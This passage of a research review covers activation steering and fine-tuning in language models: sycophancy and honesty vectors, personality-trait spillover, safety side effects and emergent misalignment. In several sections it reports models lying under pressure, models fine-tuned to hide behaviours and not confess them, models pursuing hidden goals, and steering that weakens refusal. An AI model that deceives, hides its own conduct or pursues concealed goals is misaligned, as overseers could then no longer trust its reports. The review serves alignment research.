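| Genuine agreement subtracted | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Genuine agreement added | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Each vector mostly affected the behaviour it was named after, which is better evidence that the two behaviours are separate. But every rate changed by less than 5 points, so a vector that works well on arithmetic gave little control over misconceptions.

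In longer conversations, where users kept pressing a false belief, the separation was less clear. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, while the vector for genuine agreement had almost no effect on when it gave in. But both vectors made the model reverse its position slightly more often, by similar amounts.

The evidence on praise has a different weakness. The researchers measured praise by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective and using a classifier to judge how flattering the adjective was. A vector could change that adjective without making the model flatter people in ordinary conversation.

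### Agreement on both sides of a topic

Buchan used the dual-stance test to see whether steering against sycophancy also reduces agreement with true claims. The user took opposite sides of each of 25 main topics, from matters of taste, such as cats and dogs, to settled science. To steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Buchan averaged its activations just before it disagreed, subtracted the average just before it agreed, and added the difference at layer 8.

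Testing only one side of a question can make a stable preference look like sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and usually rejected the claim that films are better, so it consistently preferred books. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic only if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Seven topics met this standard, and most were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee.

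Agreement on those seven topics fell by 89%, against 14% for comparable true statements. Across all the settled facts, including some the model had been less ready to affirm, agreement with the true side fell by 20%. The steered model was less willing to say that the Moon landing was real or that vaccines don't cause autism. Testing only the false claims would have missed this, because the model almost never agreed with them in the first place.

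Buchan could use the lower of the model's two agreement rates on a topic to predict how far steering would reduce agreement. If a model agrees with one side 95% of the time and the other 80%, the lower rate is 80%. This rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the effect of steering on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. The vector may mainly reduce agreement for which the model has little basis. Buchan acknowledges this possibility, noting that the rate may measure how shallow the agreement is instead of how sycophantic it is.

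The prompt mattered even more than the topic. Average agreement on the sycophantic topics was 93% when the prompt told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation, 5% with a neutral prompt, and 2% with a prompt that called the model an expert. Yet steering did more damage under the neutral prompt, where there was almost no sycophancy to remove, than under the casual one. At half the original strength, it cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, but by only 3% under the casual prompt.

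### Why the two results can both hold

Vennemeyer and colleagues could change agreement with false claims while barely changing agreement with true ones, but Buchan could not. One likely reason is that Buchan subtracted all agreement from all disagreement, which mixed true and false claims in each half of the contrast. The other likely reason is the choice of layer, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement have almost the same direction in early layers.

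Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for whether the user's claim is true. Genuine agreement is (2, 1), sycophantic agreement is (2, −1), and disagreement is (0, 0), whether the claim is true or false. Subtracting the average of the other three cases from each kind of agreement gives two vectors:

genuine agreement = (1.33, 1.33)

sycophantic agreement = (1.33, −1.33)

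These two vectors are at right angles, although they contain the same amount of agreement. Subtracting disagreement from agreement, as Buchan did with the sign reversed, gives (2, 0), which overlaps equally with both. In an early layer, the second number might be only 0.07 or −0.07. The two vectors would then have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and no contrast could separate them well.

This explanation is an inference, because neither paper tried both vectors on the same questions. It fits Buchan's finding that the steering vector overlapped about equally with the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement. But Buchan also found that these two groups of activations varied along clearly different directions even at layer 8, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers represent all agreement alike. Some of that difference may come from the subject matter, since one group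 was mostly about pets, drinks and seasons and the other was about science.

The two papers also use "sycophancy" for different behaviours. For Vennemeyer and colleagues, it is agreement with a claim that contradicts the model's own knowledge. Buchan's model did this less than 6% of the time on settled facts, and its sycophancy was mostly endorsing opposite tastes. A vector that removes one of these behaviours might not remove the other.

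Earlier researchers managed to steer sycophancy as a whole, which is possible even if it has separate parts. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a contrast between mixed examples produces a vector that overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture. For example, an instruction to please the user invites both agreement and praise, so the resulting vector can increase both, by amounts that depend on the examples.

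Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose another way to break down sycophancy, as a combination of ordinary personality traits. In a 3-billion-parameter model, their sycophancy vector was closest to the one for extraversion. It also resembled the vector for honesty-humility, although flattering others to get what you want is associated with a low score on that trait. The researchers suggest that the trait's modesty component may explain this resemblance. They had not yet steered with the vectors, so the similarities don't show that extraversion causes sycophancy.

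### What a less sycophantic model would be like

A model that no longer accepts false claims may still tell the user "You are brilliant, but 18 − 12 = 6." Such a character can be coherent, because a kind teacher might correct and praise a pupil in the same sentence. It is harder to imagine a character who becomes less sure that the Earth is round because they stopped flattering people. Buchan's vector made the model more contrary rather than more candid.

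Ordinary models already praise people more excessively in some subjects than in others. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) uses the quality of a contribution and the person's expected ability to estimate how much praise the contribution deserves, and counts anything beyond that as excessive. For example, a five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who does. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its answers about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of those about chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning.

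Part of this difference may be reasonable, since a chemistry answer is either right or wrong, while it is natural to comment on the quality of a moral argument. People also disagree about how much praise is too much. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged the same answers had an agreement score of 0.58, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A steered model that flatters philosophers and not chemists may therefore have done so before it was steered.

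### Four kinds of honesty

Honesty covers at least four behaviours:

| Kind of honesty | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Giving true answers | The model gives the right date for a battle |
| Not lying under pressure | A salesperson's assistant won't state a figure that it believes is wrong |
| Admitting uncertainty | The model says that it doesn't know the date |
| Disclosing its own conduct | The model reports that it deleted the wrong file |

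None of these guarantees the others. Someone who is mistaken can give a false answer in good faith. A model can also hide a file's deletion without lying, by never mentioning it. Anthropic noted in an August 2026 article on lie detectors that a model can conceal a lot "without asserting anything false".

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates lying from being wrong. It establishes what a model believes, pressures it to say something else, and checks whether it contradicts its belief. The situations include writing professional correspondence, reporting statistics and responding to requests for disinformation, according to *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were no more honest. Many leading models scored well on tests of truthfulness but still lied often under pressure.

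Early work on steering concerned different kinds of honesty. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues tried to make models give true answers by steering selected attention heads along directions related to truth, which they found with probes (simple classifiers that read activations). In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues made an honesty vector that could also monitor a model while it answered. *The Road To Honest AI* describes a model that truthfully reported a grade of D− while the monitor showed a slight sign of dishonesty. The model had given "D" a probability of 39.8% and "C" 37.3%, so it had come close to lying about its grade.

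### One honesty vector in several settings

Herbster and colleagues ran the broadest of these honesty-steering tests. They built their vector from the fourth kind of honesty, disclosure of the model's own conduct. In each of 50 scenarios, the prompt described a mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asked about the model's work. Each prompt had two versions that differed only in a final instruction to either report truthfully or deflect. They counted leaving out the mistake as dishonest.

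Besides ordinary steering, Herbster and colleagues tried two methods that, like activation capping, steer a token only if its projection, p, is too low. Here the limit is a boundary, m, that separates honest from dishonest activations:

move to target: h′ = h + (s − p)v

mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v

Here v has length 1, and s is a projection within the honest range. Suppose m = 4, s = 6 and α = 1. Both methods raise a token's projection from 2 to 6. If the projection starts at 3.9, the first method raises it to 6, but the second raises it only to 4.1.

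They tested the vector on new scenarios of the same type while instructing the model to deceive. A judge scored Llama-3.3-70B's honesty at about 23 out of 100 without steering and between 62 and 77 with it. The model scored about 93 when instructed to be honest, so steering recovered most of the difference.

The researchers then used the same vector in settings unlike the ones it came from. One was the game *Among Us*, in which two impostors try to deceive the other players, called crewmates. The researchers steered only the impostors. They also steered a copy of the model that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made broadly harmful.

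| Measure | No steering | Move to target | Mirror |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Honesty of the harmful model on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Harmful answers from that model | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

The vector came from cases in which a model admits or hides its own mistakes, but it also reduced lying about facts. This is evidence that admitting mistakes and not lying have something in common inside the model. The MASK and *Among Us* improvements also appeared in Qwen3.6-27B, a model from a different family.

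The vector might represent something simpler than honesty, such as ignoring an instruction to deceive, since that instruction was the only difference between the two prompts. This could account for much of the improvement on MASK, where the pressure to lie also comes from the prompt. The explanation is less convincing for AuditBench, because no prompt told its models to hide anything. Researchers had fine-tuned them to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the team's own summary of its work, reports that an AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 83 to 91% of cases with the honesty vector and 42 to 44% without steering.

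The steered models' persona was less sound than their honesty scores suggest. A judge compared the steered and unsteered Llama's answers to ordinary requests. It preferred the steered model's answers only about 9% of the time with the move-to-target method and 42% with the mirror method, where 50% would mean that steering had done no harm. Ordinary steering also scored about 9%, even though it had raised honesty on MASK to 77.1%. Many tokens in ordinary answers lay close to the boundary or below it, so the move-to-target method moved them a long way needlessly.

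This also affects the *Among Us* results, where some of the impostors' losses with the move-to-target method may have come from playing badly. The mirror method's 80% is therefore a safer estimate of honesty's effect. Even then, honesty is a strange success in this game. An honest person can bluff at cards because everyone has agreed to a game that involves bluffing. A model that can't bluff in such a game is showing the trait where it has good reason not to.

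Before the fine-tuning, the harmful model had scored 56.3% for honesty and given no harmful answers. Steering raised its honesty well above that level, but more than a fifth of its answers were still harmful. A character can give bad advice without lying, so this result is not contradictory. But steering can evidently repair most of a trait without restoring the rest of the original persona.

### Why another comparison favoured fine-tuning

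In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of honesty techniques on a varied set of models that it had deliberately made dishonest. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of safety research, reports that fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 52% and that adding prompts raised it to 65%. Steering vectors did worse, reducing dishonesty by only about 15% according to *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, compared with a cut of about 60% on MASK in Herbster and colleagues' work.

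Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the examples used to build the vector and the choice of layer. AuditBench gives this some support. With the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in only 35 to 39% of cases, slightly fewer than without any steering. Honesty steering can therefore help a lot or not at all, depending on the vector, even on the same models. But the 15% and 60% figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show how much better one vector is than the other.

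Some models may also believe their false answers. Lying requires a model to believe the opposite of what it says, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) shows that models trained to lie often don't. If training has changed a model's belief as well as its answer, the model is wrong but not lying, and we shouldn't expect an honesty vector to change its answer. The researchers built 13 models and used their written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. Testing steering on models like these would make a failure easier to interpret.

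### Which kinds of honesty move together

In these experiments, steering made the model disclose more and lie less, but it did not make the model's beliefs more accurate. With the mirror method, scores on the MMLU knowledge test stayed close to those of the unsteered model. These results are consistent with honesty and knowledge being separate, and with the finding that larger models know more but lie just as readily.

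Dishonesty looks less unified in training experiments. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* argues that models can behave dishonestly without having a general disposition to deceive. In one experiment, mid-sized models trained on their own plausible but false reasoning usually ended up behaving almost exactly like models trained on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew had only a weak effect on unrelated kinds of dishonesty. The steering vector, by contrast, came from answers in which the model deliberately hid something, and a false argument need not involve any intention to hide.

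Training can also make a model more open about its goals without changing how it acts. *AI safety at the frontier* describes a method that fine-tunes models to reveal hidden goals when questioned, but the fine-tuned models could still pursue those goals. Few people would call someone an honest person if they readily admitted to stealing but kept doing it, even though the admission itself is honest.

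It is not clear whether steering for honesty also removes sycophancy. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) used honesty vectors to produce more honest alternatives to sycophantic answers, so that a judge could compare the two. This treats sycophancy as a form of dishonesty, which is reasonable when a model agrees with a false claim it would otherwise reject. It is less clearly reasonable for praise, because calling an essay "thoughtful" is seldom a clear lie. Herbster and colleagues list sycophancy among the behaviours they have not yet tested.

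None of the steering results here measures whether a model admits uncertainty, partly because of how researchers choose their questions. MASK can only use questions on which the model has a belief to contradict. In their main experiments, Vennemeyer and colleagues removed questions that the model couldn't answer reliably. In Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, the prompt states exactly what the model did wrong. A vector built from such cases isn't based on any examples of a model admitting that it doesn't know.

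Steering could make this kind of honesty worse. A model that states its beliefs more readily might also state its guesses more confidently. Or it might start saying "I don't know" to every question, much as Buchan's model became less willing to agree with anything. A useful test would need questions the model can answer and questions it can't, because "I don't know" is an honest answer only to the second kind.

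## Which other traits move when agreeableness or another trait is steered?

Steering agreeableness usually changes several other traits as well. Most of the evidence concerns the Big Five. Each of these broad personality traits is a scale with two ends, which Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, describe roughly as follows:

| Trait | High end | Low end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | Curious, imaginative, keen on new ideas | Practical, traditional, fond of routine |
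| Conscientiousness | Organised, reliable, attentive to detail | Spontaneous, flexible, careless about detail |
| Extraversion | Talkative, assertive, sociable | Reserved, independent, fond of solitude |
| Agreeableness | Cooperative, empathetic, trusting | Competitive, sceptical, direct |
| Neuroticism | Anxious, reactive, alert to threats | Calm, resilient, steady under pressure |

In the Big Two model of personality, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to occur together in people, and so do extraversion and openness. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) uses this model as a standard. A language model that became calmer and better organised as it became more agreeable would therefore resemble a person.

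### What overlapping vectors predict

If two steering vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, adding α times one of them changes the projection onto the other by cα. If behaviour changed in proportion to the projections, a cosine similarity of 0.6 would produce a side effect about 60% as large as the main effect.

Feng and colleagues used the contrast method to make a vector for each end of each trait, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine similarity of 0.60, perhaps because texts about anxious people often describe them as distracted. Raising the strength of the nervous vector from 0 to 2 increased the nervousness score by 83.8 points out of 100 and the carelessness score by 15.4 points, or 18% as much.

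The mismatch looks even larger given that the careless vector, at a strength of 1, raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8. If the two vectors are equally long, the nervous vector at a strength of 2 pushes the activation 1.2 times as far in the careless direction as that, yet carelessness reached only 18.2. Either the later layers respond mainly to the part of the careless vector that it doesn't share with the nervous vector, or the rest of the nervous vector reduces carelessness, as anxiety might in a person who checks everything twice.

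Side effects added up predictably when two vectors were combined. At a strength of 1, the "nervous" vector raised carelessness by 7.7 points and the "inventive" vector raised it by 0.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. Past behaviour predicted the side effects better than the angle between the vectors did.

Feng and colleagues varied the strength of a "compassionate" vector while holding a push towards extraversion fixed. Each unit of strength raised agreeableness by 5.3 points on average and extraversion by 0.6. They take this as evidence that the vectors are causally independent, but they measured only one of the four other traits, extraversion, which the Big Two model does not group with agreeableness. They also call their vectors approximately orthogonal (at right angles), which is hard to reconcile with the cosine similarity of 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable".

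### Agreeableness has more room to fall

Most chat models are already agreeable, so steering can lower the trait much further than it can raise it. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered five models with 4 to 24 billion parameters and had a judge score their answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. Positive steering raised Llama-3-8B's agreeableness from 4.2 to 4.5, and negative steering lowered it to 1.3. In Qwen-14B, positive steering reduced agreeableness from 3.9 to 3.7. Across the five models, negative steering lowered the trait by 1.8 to 2.9 points, while positive steering never raised it by more than 0.9.

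Feng and colleagues found a similar ceiling, with compassion rising from 90.8 to only 97.1 at a steering strength of 2. Their "self-interested" vector also had little effect, raising that trait from 7.7 to 20.8. They attribute this to safety training, but steering Llama-3-8B toward the same end of the scale produced a score of 4.75 out of 5 on another test, so the small effect isn't general.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, a 2026 audit, extends the pattern to 53 traits. Steering an 8-billion-parameter model raised hyperbole by 42 points and impoliteness by 41, averaged over layers, but slightly lowered respectfulness and peacekeeping. A ceiling effect probably explains much of the difference, since a model that is already respectful has little room to become more so. Experiments on "steering agreeableness" therefore often provide more evidence about disagreeable models than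 about very agreeable ones.

### Forcing the vectors apart

Bhandari and colleagues also found that, in four models, three directions accounted for 93 to 96% of the variation among the five trait vectors. If the vectors were perpendicular and equally long, three directions would already account for 60% of it, or 75% if their average were subtracted first. The vectors overlap substantially, but they don't reduce to a single direction.

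In a later paper, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, removed the overlap and looked at what happened to behaviour. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each trait, with the original vectors and with five modified sets. The strictest method treats all five vectors alike and makes them exactly perpendicular. For each trait, the researchers subtracted the score after negative steering from the score after positive steering, so the largest possible difference on their five-point scale is 4. With perpendicular vectors, the differences in Llama were:

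| Steered trait | Agreeableness | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.44 | −3.11 |
| Openness | 2.70 | 2.90 | 1.90 | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | 1.44 | 2.89 | −1.11 | −2.00 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | 1.88 | −0.38 | 3.00 | −2.50 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −1.38 | −2.50 | −1.63 | 3.25 |

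Steering agreeableness with a perpendicular vector still changed each of the other traits by at least 2.4 points. These changes would be close to zero if geometry determined behaviour. The largest was 3.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the original vector. In Ministral, the original agreeableness vector changed neuroticism by 3.3 points, more than it changed agreeableness (2.7). Using perpendicular vectors reduced the change in neuroticism to 2.3 points, which was still close to the 2.8-point change in agreeableness.

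The agreeableness row mostly reflects what happens when agreeableness falls. The neuroticism score under positive steering minus the score under negative steering is −3.11. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is possible only if negative steering raised neuroticism to at least 4.11, whereas the unsteered Llama scored 1.6 in the earlier paper. The row doesn't show whether making Llama more agreeable would also make it more outgoing, because it gives only the difference between the two steered scores.

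The spillover persisted partly because making vectors perpendicular can leave them almost unchanged. For example, two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. Turning each one outwards by 15 degrees makes them perpendicular, but each still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its original. By Bhandari and colleagues' measure, the perpendicular vectors in Llama retained 83 to 94% of the original signal, which helps explain why they had similar effects.

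Removing the overlap also made the text less fluent. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 out of 5 under positive steering and from 3.8 to 2.8 under negative steering. The 5.0 and 3.8 come from the earlier paper, so differences between the two experiments may account for some of the drop. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the overlap contains something the model needs to write well. A cruder method, which adjusted the vectors one at a time, reversed two of them in Llama, so that steering towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3 points.

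*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports independent control of all five traits. Its method trains the vectors in sequence, so that each one accounts for how the earlier ones shift the activations, and the resulting vectors are close to perpendicular. Bhandari and colleagues' results are a reason to judge the claim of independence by the model's behaviour rather than by the angles between vectors. The method also still needs testing on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

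Removing one vector's overlap with another can also leave the second vector's side effect in place. Suppose a researcher subtracts from a warmth vector the part that points towards sycophancy. Adding the new warmth vector no longer moves the activation towards sycophancy. But the sycophancy vector is unchanged, so subtracting it still moves the activation away from the original warmth direction, by cα. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that steering against sycophancy reduced warmth so much that warmth fell even when the researchers also added the corrected warmth vector.

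### Five trait names for one readiness to act

Perpendicular vectors can also have the same main effect under different names, as in Yap's agent experiment, where all five vectors made the model ask for help less often. Yap scored each trait with a simple measure over 50 runs:

- **autonomy:** whether the run contains no questions to the user;
- **tool use:** the number of tool calls other than questions;
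- **persistence:** the number of turns the agent takes;
- **risk:** the share of tool calls that run code or write files;
- **deference:** whether the run contains at least one question to the user.

The results below are in Cohen's d, which divides the change in the average by the typical spread between runs. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. All of them used a steering strength of 2.

| Vector | Autonomy | Deference | Tool use | Persistence | Risk |
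| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

No vector had its largest effect on its own trait. The deference vector made the model less deferential, and the persistence vector made it give up sooner.

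The measures' trait names are also misleading. Autonomy and deference are the same count with opposite signs, so their columns mirror each other. The highest autonomy score, 1.29, is what the formula gives if 27 of the 50 unsteered runs and all 50 steered runs contain no questions. Inactive runs count towards the autonomy score, and the share of runs with no tool calls rose from 38% to 70% with the risk vector.

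The tool-use and risk vectors are the cleanest to compare geometrically because they come from the same layer. They were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.065, yet both reduced the number of questions the model asked the user. Evidently, different vectors can shift the choice between asking and acting in the same direction. The model seems to make that choice before it starts to write, because adding the autonomy vector only while the model read the prompt had a detectable effect, but adding it only while the model wrote did not.

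The vectors had different effects on tool use, however. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions and none ran code. With the deference vector, 16% were questions, 15% ran code and 63% were web searches, a more even mix than with the autonomy or tool-use vector.

### Side effects on refusal and other safety behaviour

Steering personality can also change how readily a model helps with harmful requests. Without steering, Feng and colleagues' Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The two agreeableness vectors, compassionate and self-interested, changed this rate by about a percentage point or less. The careless and inventive vectors raised it to 29.1% and 29.8%, while the nervous and traditional vectors lowered it to 21.1% and 20.5%. These modest shifts fit the characters, since a nervous or traditional person might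 well be slower to help with something dangerous.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at spillover in the other direction, from safety behaviour to social behaviour. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, using five methods, and tested the results on 18 datasets. Their measure of overall spillover is

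spillover = √(mean of squared changes)

If four scores change by 0, 0, 0 and 20 points, this measure gives 10 rather than the plain average of 5, so one large side effect counts for more than several small ones.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, were among the most affected whatever the researchers steered, with a deterioration of 76% in the worst case. Suppressing refusal, for example, tended to make models more sycophantic. Moral and political judgements also changed. Steering against one kind of hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Applying the steering vector only to relevant prompts usually reduced these side effects but did not eliminate them.

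Reasoning changed little, with average spillover below 2%. Bhandari and colleagues likewise found that steering agreeableness in Llama-3-8B changed its score on the MMLU knowledge test by less than a point in either direction. But *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports an average gap of 8.06% in task performance between high and low agreeableness, and which of the two performed better varied between models and tasks.

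Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found a case where making a model less sycophantic worsened one measure of safety, although a less sycophantic model might be expected to refuse more readily. They used preventative steering, in which the researcher adds the sycophancy vector while fine-tuning the model on sycophantic examples and removes it before using the model. Because the vector supplies the trait during training, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it.

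In Llama-3.1-8B, training with the vector reduced sycophancy to 27.9%, from at least 89% after the same training without it. But the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. On another test, XSTest, compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the rise on HarmBench could be partly due to chance. Results also differed between tests in the two Qwen models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, HarmBench results didn't change, results on a third test improved slightly, and compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

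The same method had a much larger effect with a hallucination vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench attacks succeeded 72.3% of the time after ordinary training on hallucinated answers, but only 4.4% of the time when the vector was added during training. Hallucination fell only to 77.3%. Training on hallucinated answers had probably weakened refusal, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. The result is therefore hard to separate from the effects of fine-tuning, which causes its own spillover that Hunter and colleagues describe as structured but hard to predict.

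### A recognisable character or a blunt push?

Spillover looks more like a character when it is selective and makes the model worse at some things as well as better at others. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), steering towards openness made a model more adaptable, persuasive and creative than steering away from it, but worse at structured tasks such as managing responsibilities. A general improvement in its answers would not have caused that decline. Steering towards agreeableness strengthened cooperation and conflict handling, which also fits human research, although a merely pleasant tone might explain some of the improvement.

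Blas and colleagues compared models with people more systematically. They steered 13 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and checked whether pairs of traits moved together as the Big Two model of human personality predicts. A pair counted as a match only if steering each trait both up and down moved the other in the predicted direction. No model showed the full human pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness matched in 10 models, and agreeableness and low neuroticism in nine, but extraversion and openness matched in only four, and conscientiousness and low neuroticism in one.

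These matches concern the direction of spillover, not its size. A trait that rises by 0.1 points in step with agreeableness can correlate with it as strongly as one that rises by 2 points. Blas and colleagues also scored their sweeps of steering strength with small classifiers that were given the answer but not the question. They say this measures behaviour through style, so traits with similar vocabulary could appear to move together.

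Bhandari and colleagues' table contains evidence for both readings. Steering Llama towards conscientiousness made it more agreeable but less extraverted, and steering it towards extraversion slightly lowered conscientiousness. The first result suggests a dutiful, reserved character, and the second suggests a sociable, less orderly one. A single scale from unpleasant to pleasant can't produce this pattern of changes.

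Steering agreeableness may just make the model better or worse in every respect, and this is harder to rule out than for any other trait. In the same table, steering towards agreeableness raised openness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism, all by similar amounts. The Big Two model explains why conscientiousness and neuroticism would move with agreeableness, but not why openness and extraversion would move just as strongly. In a more human pattern, greater agreeableness would also somewhat reduce scepticism or competitiveness, which belong to the low end of agreeableness and are often useful.

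## What does fine-tuning on one trait do to the others?

Fine-tuning a model on one trait usually changes many others too. These side effects are similar across models, but they only loosely match how traits correlate in people. Some appear no matter which trait the training examples show.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case is emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comments. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate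 was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

The harm was broad but uneven. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, but left those instructions out of the training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained models gave misaligned answers more often when the format of a question more closely resembled the training data. The models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply inside a Python template. A template shouldn't make a coherent persona more malicious, so this variation is evidence of a fractured one.

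The original model partly determines where misalignment appears after narrow fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict, to some extent, how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Fine-tuning on a harmful character can spread harm more strongly than fine-tuning on mistakes. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to questions about health, careers or car maintenance, written in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. Both models carried the character over to subjects outside their training, though less strongly for evil than for the other two. Training on advice that was merely wrong produced almost no misalignment,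 strictly defined as clear malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. These results show that a trait can spread across subjects, but not whether training on it changes other traits.

Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves a model's activations along the same trait vectors used for steering, and that larger movements go with larger changes in behaviour. The vectors can also keep working after fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector came from the original Llama model, but it still made the misaligned copy more honest. This suggests that the old vector overlapped with whatever controls honesty in the new model. Herbster and colleagues go further and conclude that fine-tuning had not rotated the direction of honesty, but quite different vectors can have the same effect.

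### A spillover score for 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues measured side effects far more systematically. They chose 24 traits, including agreeableness, sycophancy, spitefulness, power-seeking and a tendency to claim to be sentient. Then they tried to raise each one in Qwen3.5-9B, in the base version of that model (before post-training) and in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods, though not every method with every model:

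- a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation;
- eight example answers in the prompt;
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers that a judge scored highly for the trait.

A question about one trait can also test another. To limit this overlap, the researchers scored every reference answer on all the other traits and rewrote or replaced questions that affected several traits at once. The judge also discarded any answer that gave no evidence about the trait being tested.

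To calculate spillover, they first converted each judge score, s, from a scale of 0 to 100 into a fraction between 0 and 1:

q = (s + 0.5) / 101

The model's score for trait B is then an average over the test questions:

score(B) = average of ln(q / (1 − q)) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms for trait B, across questions and across all the versions of the model. The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in this score:

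S(A → B) = score(B) after raising A − score(B) before

A spillover of 1 means that trait B rose by one standard deviation. The logarithm gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale, where scores have little room left to move. Before division by σ, a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.40, while a rise from 89 to 99 counts as 2.14.

A spillover matrix has one row for each trait the researchers tried to raise and one column for each trait they measured. The diagonal cells show the intended changes, and the other cells show the spillover.

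Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of 240 runs because they barely changed the trait they targeted. Fine-tuning for agreeableness failed this test in both Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron, so the results for that trait come only from the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant. One likely reason for the failures is that the two assistant models were already agreeable and had little room to become more so, which also limits steering.

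### How large and how predictable is the spillover?

In a typical run, the other traits changed on average 27% as much as the target trait. This proportion was similar for all four methods, and larger changes in the target came with larger side effects. Some individual side effects were large. For example, fine-tuning models to express more certainty lowered their agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations.

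The researchers then tested what could predict the spillover from fine-tuning. They scored each prediction by rank correlation, which is 1 if the prediction puts the effects in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning the other two models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| Prompting the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
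| Reinforcement learning for the trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| The best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts of its own changes | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from trait B to trait A | 0.18 |

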